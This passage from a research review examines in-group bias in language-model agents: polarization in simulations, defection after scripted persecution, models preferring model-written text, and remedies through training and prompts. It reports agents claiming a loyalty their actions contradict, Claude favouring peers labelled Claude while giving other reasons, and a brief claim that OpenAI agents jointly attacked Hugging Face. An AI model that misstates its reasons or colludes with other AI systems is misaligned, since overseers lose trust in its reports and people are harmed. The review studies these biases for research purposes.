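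In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion and chose whether to contact an agent it already knew or a new one. It then tried to persuade that agent, read the messages it had received and updated its own opinion. It could also end its connection with another agent. The share of neutral agents eventually fell to 22.5% for party support, 0.4% for gun control and 5.1% for abortion, as most agents joined a left-leaning or right-leaning camp.

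The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because right-leaning agents often wrote messages or adopted opinions that contradicted their own position. When Piao and colleagues told agents to check for these contradictions, the two camps became about equal in size. The check may also have made agents less likely to change their opinions, but they had already polarized without it.

The paper's polarization score needs care because it measures how extreme opinions are, not how divided. The researchers number the opinions from −2 to 2, ignore the sign and take the average:

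polarization = average distance from the neutral opinion

The score is 2 if half the agents hold opinion −2 and half hold 2, but it is also 2 if every agent holds opinion 2, so the score alone doesn't show division. The final distribution of opinions is better evidence, and it does show two camps. When Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' chosen connections with a random or fixed network, one camp came to dominate, so the division depended on agents choosing whom to talk to.

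Agents increasingly avoided opponents and talked to their own side. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions were within the same side. Agents also formed better impressions of their own side and described it more positively. The experiment measures disagreement, avoidance and a preference for one's own side, but not hostility in the sense of harming another group, because agents had no way to take anything from an opponent or punish one.

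Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that similar agents also cluster on Chirper.ai, a social media platform whose users are language-model agents. Their data cover a year of activity by 32,000 agents, so the clustering isn't limited to small simulations. Agents don't always form opposing camps, however. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation in which agents moved toward agreement over several rounds of debate. Those agents were all alike and had no network of chosen contacts, which may be why they didn't split.

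### Excluded, blamed and robbed

Chen gave agents a reason to resent the other group without telling them how they felt. The agents played ten ordinary rounds of dividing points, then five scripted rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed their group. Each agent then made a costly allocation between peers from the two groups.

This persecution had no consistent effect on favoritism across the 15 OpenAI models. GPT-4o favored its own group by 2.4 points more than after neutral rounds, while GPT-5.1 did so by 2.0 points less. Some models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, already favored their own group too strongly to show an increase. The drop in GPT-5.1 is harder to explain, but the model may have kept more points for itself, which would not indicate goodwill toward the persecutors.

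Agents also could not take points back. The worst they could do to the other group was give it nothing, and many did that even after an ordinary history, so the test could miss even a large increase in hostility.

GPT-6 Astra's reaction was unusual. After persecution, its group identification rose by 4.5 points on a scale from −6 to 6, and more so when the persecution was more severe. Astra also treated familiar peers differently. But when it chose between strangers from the two groups, its favoritism stayed at exactly zero, regardless of severity. Chen interprets this pattern as a reaction against the persecutors rather than an attachment to the group. The result also suggests that Astra did not hold the persecution against everyone who shared the persecutors' group label.

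### Paying to leave

When there were only two groups, almost no persecuted agents said they would leave their group, since that would have meant joining their persecutors. After Chen added a neutral third group, about 90% of persecuted GPT-4.1 mini agents said they would leave, as did 23–30% of persecuted GPT-4o agents. None of the persecuted agents using GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o3, Astra or one other model said they would.

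Agents behaved differently when they could actually give up three points to leave their group. Every persecuted agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Astra left, as did between 30% and 72% of those running on o3, o4-mini and the leading GPT-5 models. Of the agents that left, 82–100% joined the neutral group and the rest joined the persecutors.

Chen describes this as hidden defection, with agents claiming a loyalty that their actions contradict. The offer alone can't explain why they left, because agents in most models never paid to leave after neutral rounds. But leaving isn't necessarily disloyal. An agent that expects more robberies could reasonably pay three points to avoid them, even if it would prefer to stay with its group in safer conditions. The question about leaving also didn't include a specific price and destination, so agents' answers to the question and to the offer may reflect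 different decisions.

A standing invitation from the third group drew away 24–80% of agents that nobody had persecuted, compared with 1–7% without an invitation. The agents that left evidently cared little about their membership. Leaving for a neutral group is a form of withdrawal, much like the response to betrayal by one's own group, and does not harm the persecutors.

### Would agents pay to harm another group?

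A limited search found no direct test of parochial altruism in language-model agents, so there is no estimate of how often they would make a sacrifice to harm another group. A direct test would have to let agents reduce the out-group's points by sacrificing something of their own. In Chen's experiments, agents had to make a sacrifice to give points or to leave, but they had no way to do harm. Abdurahman and colleagues let agents be hostile without requiring any sacrifice.

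There is better evidence that agents will make sacrifices to help others. Several models in Leng and Yuan's dictator games and in Chen's experiments gave up more of their own points for in-group members than for outsiders. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek models consistently pursued the collective good, even when doing so left them worse off individually. However, they did this for a whole society rather than for one group against another.

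Evidence that agents want to harm an out-group is much weaker. When agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment took points from the out-group, they gave up nothing themselves and the in-group always gained. Visible labels did not make agents in Lee's simulations criticize or gossip more, and giving less weight to an out-group majority's answers doesn't hurt anyone. Preference for one's own group is common, and so is withdrawal after mistreatment. The clearest hostility came from agents that were repeatedly told they felt threatened, and even they were rarely hostile.

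Researchers could test parochial altruism in Chen's societies by adding only one option, which would let each agent give up one point to destroy three of another agent's. The societies already include a neutral third group and a script in which one group robs another. Agents that used the option only against the peers who had robbed them would be retaliating. If they used it against strangers from the robbers' group but spared strangers from the neutral group, they would be hostile to the group itself. The most striking result would be agents giving up points to harm the other group after ordinary rounds in which nobody had mistreated them.

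## Do agents treat other AI systems as their group and humans as outsiders?

There is little evidence that language-model agents see AI systems in general as their group and humans as outsiders. GPT-4o mini agents that favored their own side over other agents stopped doing so when researchers told them that the other group was human. Models tend to choose model-written text over human-written text, but without being told who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.8 also gives more help to agents labeled as Claude than to other AI systems, so if it has an in-group, that group is narrower than AI systems in general.

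### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues ran their matrix experiment again with all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. The table gives the mean column the agents chose. Column 7 is the even split, and lower numbers favor the agent's own group.

| Out-group loss per in-group point gained | One from each group, all agents | One from each group, out-group human | Two humans |
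|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.86 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.94 |

When the out-group was human, the agents treated mixed pairs about the same as pairs from a single group, and none of the differences were statistically significant. In the one-for-one matrix, the in-group member's average lead over the out-group member was about 0.6 points, compared with about 5.7 when the out-group was other agents. The bias against other agents had grown during the experiment, but with a human out-group the choices for different kinds of pairs became more alike. The paper's title, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, therefore poorly describes how the agents behaved when they simply knew that the others were human.

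Wang and colleagues attribute the change to a learned norm of fairness to humans, which suppresses an agent's usual favoritism while the agent believes it is dealing with a human. They report that the bias returned when they undermined this belief and that a safeguard restored neutral choices.

This shows that an agent's belief about whether the other group is human matters, but it doesn't explain why. An agent that no longer believes the other group is human presumably assumes its members are agents, and the first experiment had already shown that agents favor their own group over other agents. A real person could still lose points this way, but the reason would be that the agent mistook them for another agent, not that it knew they were human and treated them worse for it.

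The even splits could have other explanations. The prompts described each agent as a boarding-school student with a name, an age and interests. When told that the other group was human, the model may have stopped playing a loyal student and answered as an AI assistant dividing points between a program and a person. It may also have treated the task as a test of bias against humans and given the answer that looks fair. Or the word "human" may have made the two groups seem more alike, since the student it was playing was presumably human too.

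Wang and colleagues could narrow down these explanations by putting humans in both groups. If the agents follow a norm of fairness to humans, they should split evenly between a human in their own group and a human in the other. If they favor the human in their own group, then something other than being human protected the out-group in the original experiment. Dropping the student role and telling the agents that they are AI systems would also help, because it is unclear whether the agents ever thought of their own group as artificial.

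### A preference for model-written text

A model can also put people at a disadvantage without being told that it is judging a person's work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. Each model wrote its own version of the texts and also judged the versions by the other four.

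The researchers tried to keep the content of each pair similar. For products, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the human description, and the models wrote new descriptions from those facts. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract and then wrote a new abstract about as long as the original. The match is weakest for films, because the models received only the title and year and had to supply the plot.

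The models chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, without being told who had written the texts. Laurito and colleagues also recruited 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, to choose between the same kinds of pairs, also without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often people and models picked the item with the model-written text.

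| Item | Text by | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with people tests whether the models' texts were simply better, in which case people should have preferred them just as often. People clearly preferred them less often for products, but the gaps were much smaller for papers and films, and there was none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that six raters per category are too few to say much about readers in general, but a few unusual raters are unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points on GPT-4's product descriptions.

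The models' preference for model-written text may be stronger than these figures indicate, because some models often chose whichever text came first. GPT-4 did so in 73% of one set of film comparisons. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this habit favored neither human nor model text, but it still pulled the results toward 50%. In their example, a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its measured preference would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%.

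Laurito and colleagues describe the result as evidence of possible discrimination against humans as a class, but they did not test whether the models recognized who had written what. They suggest a halo effect as a possible cause, in which model-like prose makes the thing it describes seem better. They also point out that human writing sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, race or nationality. If models penalize those signs, part of the apparent bias against humans may be a more familiar bias against certain groups of people.

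None of this requires loyalty to a group. An editor might keep hiring reporters from the newspaper where she trained because they write in the style she learned there, even if she reads their work with the names removed. She would be favoring a group in effect, without necessarily caring about it. Her motive matters less to the reporters she turns down. Laurito and colleagues warn that people could have to pay for a model's help with their writing to get fair consideration from other models.

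### Whose text do models prefer?

If models favored text because they recognized it as their own, each one should like its own writing more than the other models do. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this by reanalyzing the counts from Laurito and colleagues' experiments. For each pair of models, he started with the share of trials in which the choosing model picked the writing model's text over the human text, and divided it into parts:

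share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ × (same model) + error

The writer effect measures how strongly all the models favor one model's texts, and the chooser effect measures how strongly one model favors model-written text in general. "Same model" is 1 when a model judges its own writing and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text.

Across the three kinds of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The writer's own model favored its work more than the other models did in only 4 of 15 cases. Žatuchin estimates that the data had a 97% chance of revealing an extra preference of five points, so a large one is unlikely, though one of two or three points could have been missed. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says the answer is relevant to his business. But the counts he used are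 public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

This makes loyalty to one's own model an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out loyalty to AI systems as a whole, which would also lead every model to prefer every other model's text. However, that broader loyalty can't explain why all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time but GPT-3.5's only 55–76% of the time. Both writers are AI systems, so the difference must come from something about the writing. The models may prefer text that is more familiar to them. Žatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, regardless of who wrote it.

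Other experiments have found more self-preference than this one. Žatuchin mentions several in which models favored text from their own family by 3 to 12 points, and one in which simply labeling an answer as the judge's own changed the answer's score. So this experiment's result may not extend to tasks such as grading answers, or to newer models.

Models also seem to favor AI as a subject, which is different from favoring other AI systems as a group. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on careers, studies and investments usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. Years of enthusiastic writing about AI could easily produce this bias. The career advice is also meant for humans, so it would be odd to count it as favoritism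 toward machines.

### More help for the same family

Testing for loyalty among AI systems requires telling agents whom they are dealing with. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) did this in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a November preprint from Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and its fellows program. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others who may have welfare, for those others' sake. Whether AI systems have welfare is disputed, but researchers can measure whether models act as though AI systems do.

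The five models were Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Cassel and colleagues put them in seven settings:

- As a manager, the agent could comfort a subagent that had received insulting comments on its code, or complain on its behalf.
- In three settings with a coworker, it could give up computing time or other resources that the coworker needed.
- As a peer, it could encourage or help an agent that was stuck on a mathematical proof.
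- As a monitor, it could step in when one agent used harsh language toward another.
- As a researcher, it had to build an experiment that might distress another model, and could object or add protections such as a way for the model to quit.

Averaged across settings, Claude showed apparent regard for others' welfare 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for the other models. The models behaved very differently within individual settings. Grok almost never comforted anyone, but it was the most willing to give up its own jobs in a shared computing queue.

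Claude and Gemini showed more of this regard toward their own families. Claude showed it 48% of the time when the other model was also a Claude and 36% of the time otherwise. Gemini's gap was at most 13 points, the largest for any model. Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other families. These gaps are small compared with some other effects. In one of the research tasks, Claude voiced concern in 38% of cases when the user gave no reason for the experiment and in 98% when the user described it as research on AI welfare.

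Gemini's preference for its own family is harder to interpret than Claude's. Averaged over all five models, Gemini received the most help and Grok the least, so part of the reason Gemini helped Gemini more and Grok helped Grok less may be how all the models treat them. Gemini's gap also came mainly from the manager and peer settings, where the recipient's own messages could affect how much sympathy it got. Subtracting each recipient's general popularity, as Žatuchin did for writers, would show how much own-family preference remains.

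Cassel and colleagues have better evidence for Claude, because in one coworker setting they varied the other agent's stated identity separately from the model running it. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. The label had a robust effect and the underlying model had no significant effect, so Claude wasn't responding to a familiar way of writing or behaving.

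Expected competence doesn't explain the difference either, because Claude rated the two models' capabilities about equally. Its stated reasons did little to explain it. Claude usually justified sharing with a peer labeled as Claude by calling it efficient, and usually justified keeping resources from a peer with any other label by saying it was focusing on its own task. Across all seven settings, in about 10% of the transcripts where it dealt with another Claude, it admitted that the other agent's identity had influenced it. The researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning, so the true figure could be higher.

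### What the label might mean to Claude

In-group favoritism is one explanation, and some of Claude's remarks fit it. It once justified sharing a computing queue by writing, "We're both the same model doing legitimate independent work." But the name "Claude" carries information that an arbitrary label like "Blue" does not. As Cassel and colleagues point out, an agent might reasonably expect another copy of itself to reason similarly and so trust it more. They also cite research by Betley and colleagues in which Claude models favored Anthropic, so Claude might be responding to the name of its developer's product.

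A model's name can also change how Claude treats it for reasons unrelated to sharing a family. When Claude had to design experiments on 66 open models, its concern for them rose closely with their size, which it could know only from their names or from prior knowledge.

In Chen's allocation tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed little or no favoritism toward arbitrary groups. Those models are newer and the task was different, so the results don't conflict, but it remains unclear whether Opus 4.8 would favor any group it belonged to. Giving the agents meaningless team names in the same coworker setting would help test this. Including a peer with no stated identity would also provide a neutral baseline for the 51% and 15% figures.

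The effect also depends on the agent's role. In another coworker setting, Claude almost always shared when the prompt made it responsible for everyone's progress, and almost never when the prompt made it responsible only for its own service. The difference between how often it shared with a Claude peer and with a GPT peer was largest when the prompt gave little detail about Claude's role.

Cassel and colleagues call the welfare regard they measured "apparent" because an agent may share resources to serve some larger goal, or add protections to an experiment because it avoids anything that resembles harm. It may also be following human manners or extending its usual helpfulness to whoever asks. Nobody has shown that group feeling drove OpenAI's agents when they jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Cassel and colleagues, the evaluation organization METR found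 "a general inclination to help their peers", but the reason for that inclination remains unclear.

### One tendency or several?

A tendency to side with AI systems against humans doesn't explain all of these results. Agents with this tendency would take points from a group they knew to be human, but Wang and colleagues' agents split the points almost evenly. The tendency also doesn't explain why Claude would help another Claude more than a GPT. It would explain a preference for model-written text, but so would familiarity, which also explains why the models liked some AI writers much more than others.

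The settings with labels don't show a consistent preference for AI over humans either. In Soffer and colleagues' conformity tests, an AI label made a wrong majority slightly more persuasive, but a human label made little difference. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues had agents play trust games. In these games, one player sends money, the amount is multiplied, and the other player decides how much to return. Most of the agents sent less to AI partners than to humans, which is the opposite of what favoritism toward other AI systems would produce. However, the models are old, and they may have sent more to humans because they predicted larger returns.

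Three separate tendencies fit the evidence better. Models tend to be fair when a prompt makes it clear that a human is involved, whether because of a specific norm or because they recognize a sensitive question. They also prefer a certain kind of prose, even without information about its author. Finally, they respond to names and labels, which can lead them to favor a model family, as happened with Claude and in the voting blocs that Del Giudice and colleagues observed. This last tendency may have more than one cause, since a label can suggest trustworthiness or a way to coordinate as well as group membership.

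The evidence that these tendencies are separate is indirect, because each result comes from different models doing different tasks. GPT-4o mini divided the points, five models from 2024 or earlier judged the texts, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the clearest family bias. Some of the apparent differences between tendencies could therefore be differences between models. A single experiment could test this by having one model choose between two sellers, one labeled human and the other AI, while separately varying who wrote each pitch and which seller gets the human label. If the tendencies are separate, the model should favor model-written pitches under either label, and the human label should affect its choice regardless of who wrote the pitch.

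A model that would split points evenly with someone it knows to be human may still favor a job application written by another model over that person's, because nothing in the comparison indicates that the choice involves fairness to a human.

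## Does training reduce these biases?

Training can widen or narrow the gap between how a language model writes about "us" and about "them", depending on the training text. It is much less clear whether training changes how agents treat other groups. The main studies scored sentences and answers to questions, and did not test how models divide resources between an in-group and an out-group.

### Training on partisan tweets

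Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of text. Training models from scratch on unbiased text would have cost too much, so Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether training text affects the bias. They fine-tuned 12 models, four sizes each of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ (an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM), for one pass through tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. They then repeated the "We are" and "They are" test.

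Both gaps grew in every model. The pooled odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for positive sentences and from 1.83 to 6.50 for negative sentences. After training on Democratic tweets, the smallest GPT-2 wrote, "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

Hu and colleagues interpret the first increase as stronger in-group solidarity. But that odds ratio compares the two pronouns, so it also rises if a model becomes less positive about "them". Regression coefficients in the preprint by Hu and colleagues indicate that this is what happened. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a positive "They are" sentence by 0.41. For "We are" sentences, the multiplier was 0.41 × 2.48, or about 1.02, which is almost no change. The table applies these coefficients, and the matching ones for negative sentences, to the average shares before fine-tuning:

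| Sentences | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| "We are", positive | 47% | 47% |
| "They are", positive | 32% | 16% |
| "We are", negative | 11% | 21% |
| "They are", negative | 19% | 62% |

Fine-tuning on the tweets made the models more negative in general and far more negative about "them", but not more positive about "us". By this estimate, most "They are" sentences were negative afterward.

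### Removing the biased sentences

Hu and colleagues next removed sentences from the tweets to see which ones were responsible. They used a dictionary to find sentences with a "we" or "they" word, and VADER, a program that scores sentiment mainly from a word list, to label them positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the data. One version contained everything. The other six kept either half or none of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both.

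| Sentences removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Both gaps much larger than in the original GPT-2, especially with Republican tweets |
| Half of either kind | Gaps slightly smaller, but similar |
| All of either kind | Gaps smaller again |
| All of both kinds | Gaps similar to the original GPT-2's or smaller, with almost no gap in positive sentences |

For comparison, the original GPT-2 had odds ratios of 2.53 for positive sentences and 2.34 for negative ones.

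This is good evidence that training text can cause the bias. The model and the training method stayed the same, and the gap depended on which sentences the tweets contained. The filtered tweets came from the same people, so the models probably hadn't just picked up the general style of Twitter. The results also make it plausible that GPT-2's original bias came from the same kinds of sentences, given that ordinary web text has the same pattern, but they don't prove it.

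The results are weaker evidence that developers could prevent the bias by filtering the much larger body of text they use for pretraining, the first stage of training. When Hu and colleagues removed both positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them", the remaining tweets leaned in favor of "them". Yet the model did not end up clearly favoring "them". Its gaps only returned to about their original size or somewhat below. The filtered tweets may therefore have offset what GPT-2 had already learned, which is different from preventing it from learning the bias.

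A filter based on pronouns also misses many hostile sentences. "Democrats have failed America" contains neither "we" nor "they", so it would stay in the data. In the preprint, removing only the negative sentences about "them" from the Republican tweets still left GPT-2's "They are" sentences slightly more negative than before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many more ways to express the same attitude, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove news about crimes and famines. Hu and colleagues also worry that filtering could make the data less representative of people's actual views.

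The preprint said that removing bias from pretraining text would probably reduce models' bias further, but the published article says only that the results suggest promising directions. The more cautious wording is better, because the filtering experiment used only the smallest GPT-2 model. Researchers could test the idea directly by training two small models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on text with the same number of sentences removed at random.

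### Instruction tuning

Developers usually train chatbots with instruction tuning, often followed by preference tuning on human judgments of answers, rather than by fine-tuning on partisan tweets. Hu and colleagues compared three families of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The gap in negative sentences was significantly smaller after instruction tuning, but the gap in positive ones did not change significantly. In the preprint, the odds ratio changed by a factor of 0.76 for negative sentences (95% interval 0.68 to 0.85) and 1.02 for positive ones (0.93 to 1.10).

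The preprint's results for individual models, all from the two-word prompt, show that the average hides large differences between families:

| Base model and tuned version | Positive, base | Positive, tuned | Negative, base | Negative, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 560M | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 1.1B | 1.58 | 1.82 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 1.7B | 2.54 | 1.70 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
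| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 3B | 1.82 | 1.73 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| OPT and OPT-IML, 1.3B | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| OPT and OPT-IML, 30B | 1.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 | 2.57 |
| Pythia 2.8B and Dolly 2.0 3B | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.83 | 2.69 |
| Pythia 6.9B and Dolly 2.0 7B | 1.96 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Pythia 12B and Dolly 2.0 12B | 1.97 | 1.96 | 2.17 | 1.91 |

The gap in negative sentences fell sharply in all four BLOOM models. In the other five pairs, it fell modestly in three and rose substantially in two, so there was no reduction on average. The content of the instruction data probably matters more than whether a model has had instruction tuning at all.

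The improvement in BLOOMZ was also easy to undo, since both of its gaps grew after fine-tuning on partisan tweets.

### Preference tuning and the problem of the prompt

The published article adds a comparison of base models with preference-tuned ones, such as Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat. The preference-tuned models tended to have smaller gaps in both positive and negative sentences. Hu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of tuning reduce the bias, though they note some preference-tuned models still favor "us".

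However, the preference-tuned models received the longer prompt, with a random web sentence as context, while the base models received only the two words. A few instruction-tuned models could handle both prompts, and their odds ratios show how much the prompt matters by itself:

| Model | Positive, two words | Positive, with context | Negative, two words | Negative, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
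| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 2.01 | 1.45 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Dolly 2.0 12B | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 0.94 | 1.32 | 8.66 | 1.27 |

Without further training, the longer prompt eliminated Dolly's gap in positive sentences and most of Gemma's gap in negative ones. The random sentence in the longer prompt gives the model a topic, which may leave less room for the pronoun to affect the tone. The prompt could easily account for some of the drop in Llama 2 7B's odds ratio for negative sentences, from 3.87 in the base model to 0.79 in the chat version.

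The Tulu 2 models allow a fairer comparison because the versions with and without preference tuning received the same prompt. Preference tuning lowered the odds ratio for positive sentences from 1.63 to 1.04 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 1.39 to 0.92 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, it raised the odds ratio slightly for positive sentences, from 1.27 to 1.39, and more for negative sentences, from 0.99 to 1.53. These results give some support to the claim that preference tuning helps, at least in the larger models, but they come from only one model family, which is now old.

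### Training on friendly contact

Other researchers have trained models specifically to be less prejudiced. In *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) based their training on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. According to this hypothesis, contact between groups reduces prejudice under conditions such as equal status and common goals.

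Researchers wrote prompts using nearly 600 descriptions of people, covering religion, age, disability and ten other categories. One prompt asked, "Should I collaborate with [deaf] students on a project?" Other versions first described a good or bad experience with such students, or replaced "collaborate" with a verb like "avoid". The researchers counted an answer as biased if it refused contact, even when the prompt described a bad experience. Llama 2's answers to these yes-or-no questions were biased 27% of the time when the prompt described no experience, 19% when it described a good one and 38% when it described a bad one.

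In two other formats, the model had to judge whether contact was likely or how often it happened. Llama 2's scores were mostly close to 50%. Half the prompts used a friendly verb and half an unfriendly one, so a model that answered "likely" every time would score 50%. The scores may mainly reflect a failure to account for the verb rather than severe prejudice.

Raj and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on prompts paired with the unbiased answers. After training on the "likely or unlikely" prompts, the share of biased answers to the yes-or-no questions fell from 27% to 2%, and from 38% to 2% when the prompt described a bad experience. The improvement extended to categories of people that were not in the training data, but not to every question format. Training on yes-or-no questions left the score on the frequency questions at about 50% whenever the prompt described an experience.

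These drops may overstate how much the model's bias fell, because the correct answer was always to accept contact. Llama 2 could have learned to answer yes to "collaborate" and no to "avoid" regardless of who was involved. Asking it about collaborating with students who had stolen the group's work would help test this.

A better check was BBQ, a separate set of questions that tests whether models fill in missing information with stereotypes. The original model answered 36.1% of the questions correctly, and the eight fine-tuned versions answered 39.2% to 43.9%, a much smaller improvement than on the researchers' own prompts. On questions about disability, all eight did slightly worse than the original.

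The contact prompts measured willingness to deal with a described group, and BBQ measured reliance on stereotypes. Neither test measured in-group favoritism, because Llama 2 had no group of its own in either.

A September 2026 follow-up, *Debias It Yourself* by Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, shares this limit. The researchers turned five techniques for reducing prejudice in people into three-step procedures for models. The techniques include taking another person's perspective and recalling positive contact, though a model has no such contact to recall. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B on 500 examples of the procedures and 100 ordinary instructions, then tested them on five sets of questions about stereotypes.

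Fine-tuning alone produced only modest and inconsistent improvements. Having the model revise its own answer with one of the techniques worked better, with or without fine-tuning. The five techniques worked about equally well on the smaller Llama, where Raj and colleagues compared them. This suggests that describing friendly contact has no particular advantage and that almost any prompt to reconsider a stereotype would help. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well on these tests. They leave tests on agents to future work.

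### Better sentences, same behavior?

Training may also change what ordinary chat models say more than what they do. GPT-4 showed no gap in the sentence test but favored in-group partners in Leng and Yuan's dictator games, and the instruction-tuned agents in Lee's and Chen's experiments mostly favored their own side too.

The two kinds of test also differ in whether the model is assigned a group. The agents in these experiments are told which group they belong to, while a chat model writing a sentence that begins "We are" is not. When Prama and colleagues gave chat models a political persona, their sentences became more biased too. So training may remove the bias from a model's default writing without preventing it from favoring any group it is assigned. If so, the important difference is whether the model has an assigned group, and the difference in bias between its words and its actions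 may be small.

The recent models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also complicate the claim. All three divided points evenly at first, though Astra and Sonnet 5.5 still copied a polarized history. Something in their development may therefore have changed their behavior as well as their writing, but without earlier versions to test, it is impossible to say which stage of training produced the even splits.

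To settle the question, researchers would have to give both tests to the same model at each stage of its training. OLMo would be a good choice, since Hu and colleagues tested its base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions, and Lee tested a later model from the same series. The sentence test would need to assign the model to a group, with openings such as "As members of the Blue group, we are". A base model can't reliably follow the instructions in the allocation test, but it could complete a written record of an experiment that stops just before a Blue member's choice. The tuned versions should get the same text, because changing the prompt can affect the results as much as changing the model.

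If the gap in sentences shrank by 80% between the base and final versions but the gap in points shrank by only 10%, that would be strong evidence that training had changed the model's words more than its choices. If both gaps shrank by similar amounts, the apparent conflict between earlier studies would probably come from their different models and tasks.

The same design would work for training meant to reduce prejudice. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on Raj and colleagues' contact prompts and another on the same number of unrelated instructions, then run both through Chen's ten allocation rounds. If the first copy favored its own group as much as the second did, training it to accept contact with deaf students or religious minorities would not have reduced its bias between the Blue and Gold groups.

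## Do instructions and system design reduce these biases?

Hiding group labels is the best-supported way to keep agents from favoring their own group, but it works less well once the agents have interacted. Telling a model to ignore identity may also help, though the main test used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Agents also show little favoritism after seeing everyone treated equally, so designers may be able to reduce it by controlling agents' first interactions.

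### Three prompts against favoring a similar peer

Lei and colleagues tried three remedies for agents' tendency to adopt wrong answers from peers with similar personas:

- **Ignoring identity.** The prompt tells the agent to keep its persona but judge facts objectively, without being influenced by "shared background or similarity with a peer". A reminder at the end repeats this. The agent then answers immediately.
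- **Arguing both sides.** The agent first gives at least one reason why each peer's answer might be wrong, then at least one reason why each might be right, and then decides.
- **Virtual advisers.** The agent writes what a neutral "Logician" would conclude and what a "Skeptic" would question. It then acts as chairperson and weighs their views along with its own and its peers'.

The test used only GPT-4o and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Without any of the three prompts, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's wrong answer 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points more often than the dissimilar peer's, depending on how much the two personas differed. All three prompts reduced this gap. The prompt to ignore identity worked best, followed by the prompt to argue both sides and then the one with advisers. Lei and colleagues plot the remaining bias without stating the values and don't discuss whether the prompts affected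 accuracy.

Accuracy matters here because an agent can become less biased without making fewer mistakes. Where the gap was widest, GPT-4o apparently followed the similar peer to a wrong answer 34.0% of the time and the dissimilar peer 13.2% of the time. If a remedy changed both rates to 23.6%, the bias would be zero, but the agent would still be wrong 47.2% of the time.

The simplest prompt surprisingly worked best, even though the other two make the model reason before it answers, which roughly halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiments. Arguing both sides may backfire when both peers are wrong, as in the main test, because the agent has to think of reasons to believe two wrong answers. Another missing comparison is a prompt that asks for three steps of ordinary reasoning, which would show whether the debate and the advisers add anything. The debate and the advisers each require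 three calls to the model instead of one.

The instruction to ignore identity is limited in a different way because the designer must know about the bias in advance. A warning about peers with similar backgrounds might not stop an agent from favoring its own model family or the Blue team.

Two other changes did not remove the bias. Agents still followed similar peers into error more often than dissimilar peers, even when the dissimilar peers outnumbered the similar ones three to one. The bias also persisted at every temperature Lei and colleagues tried (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

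### Giving the model the other side's identity

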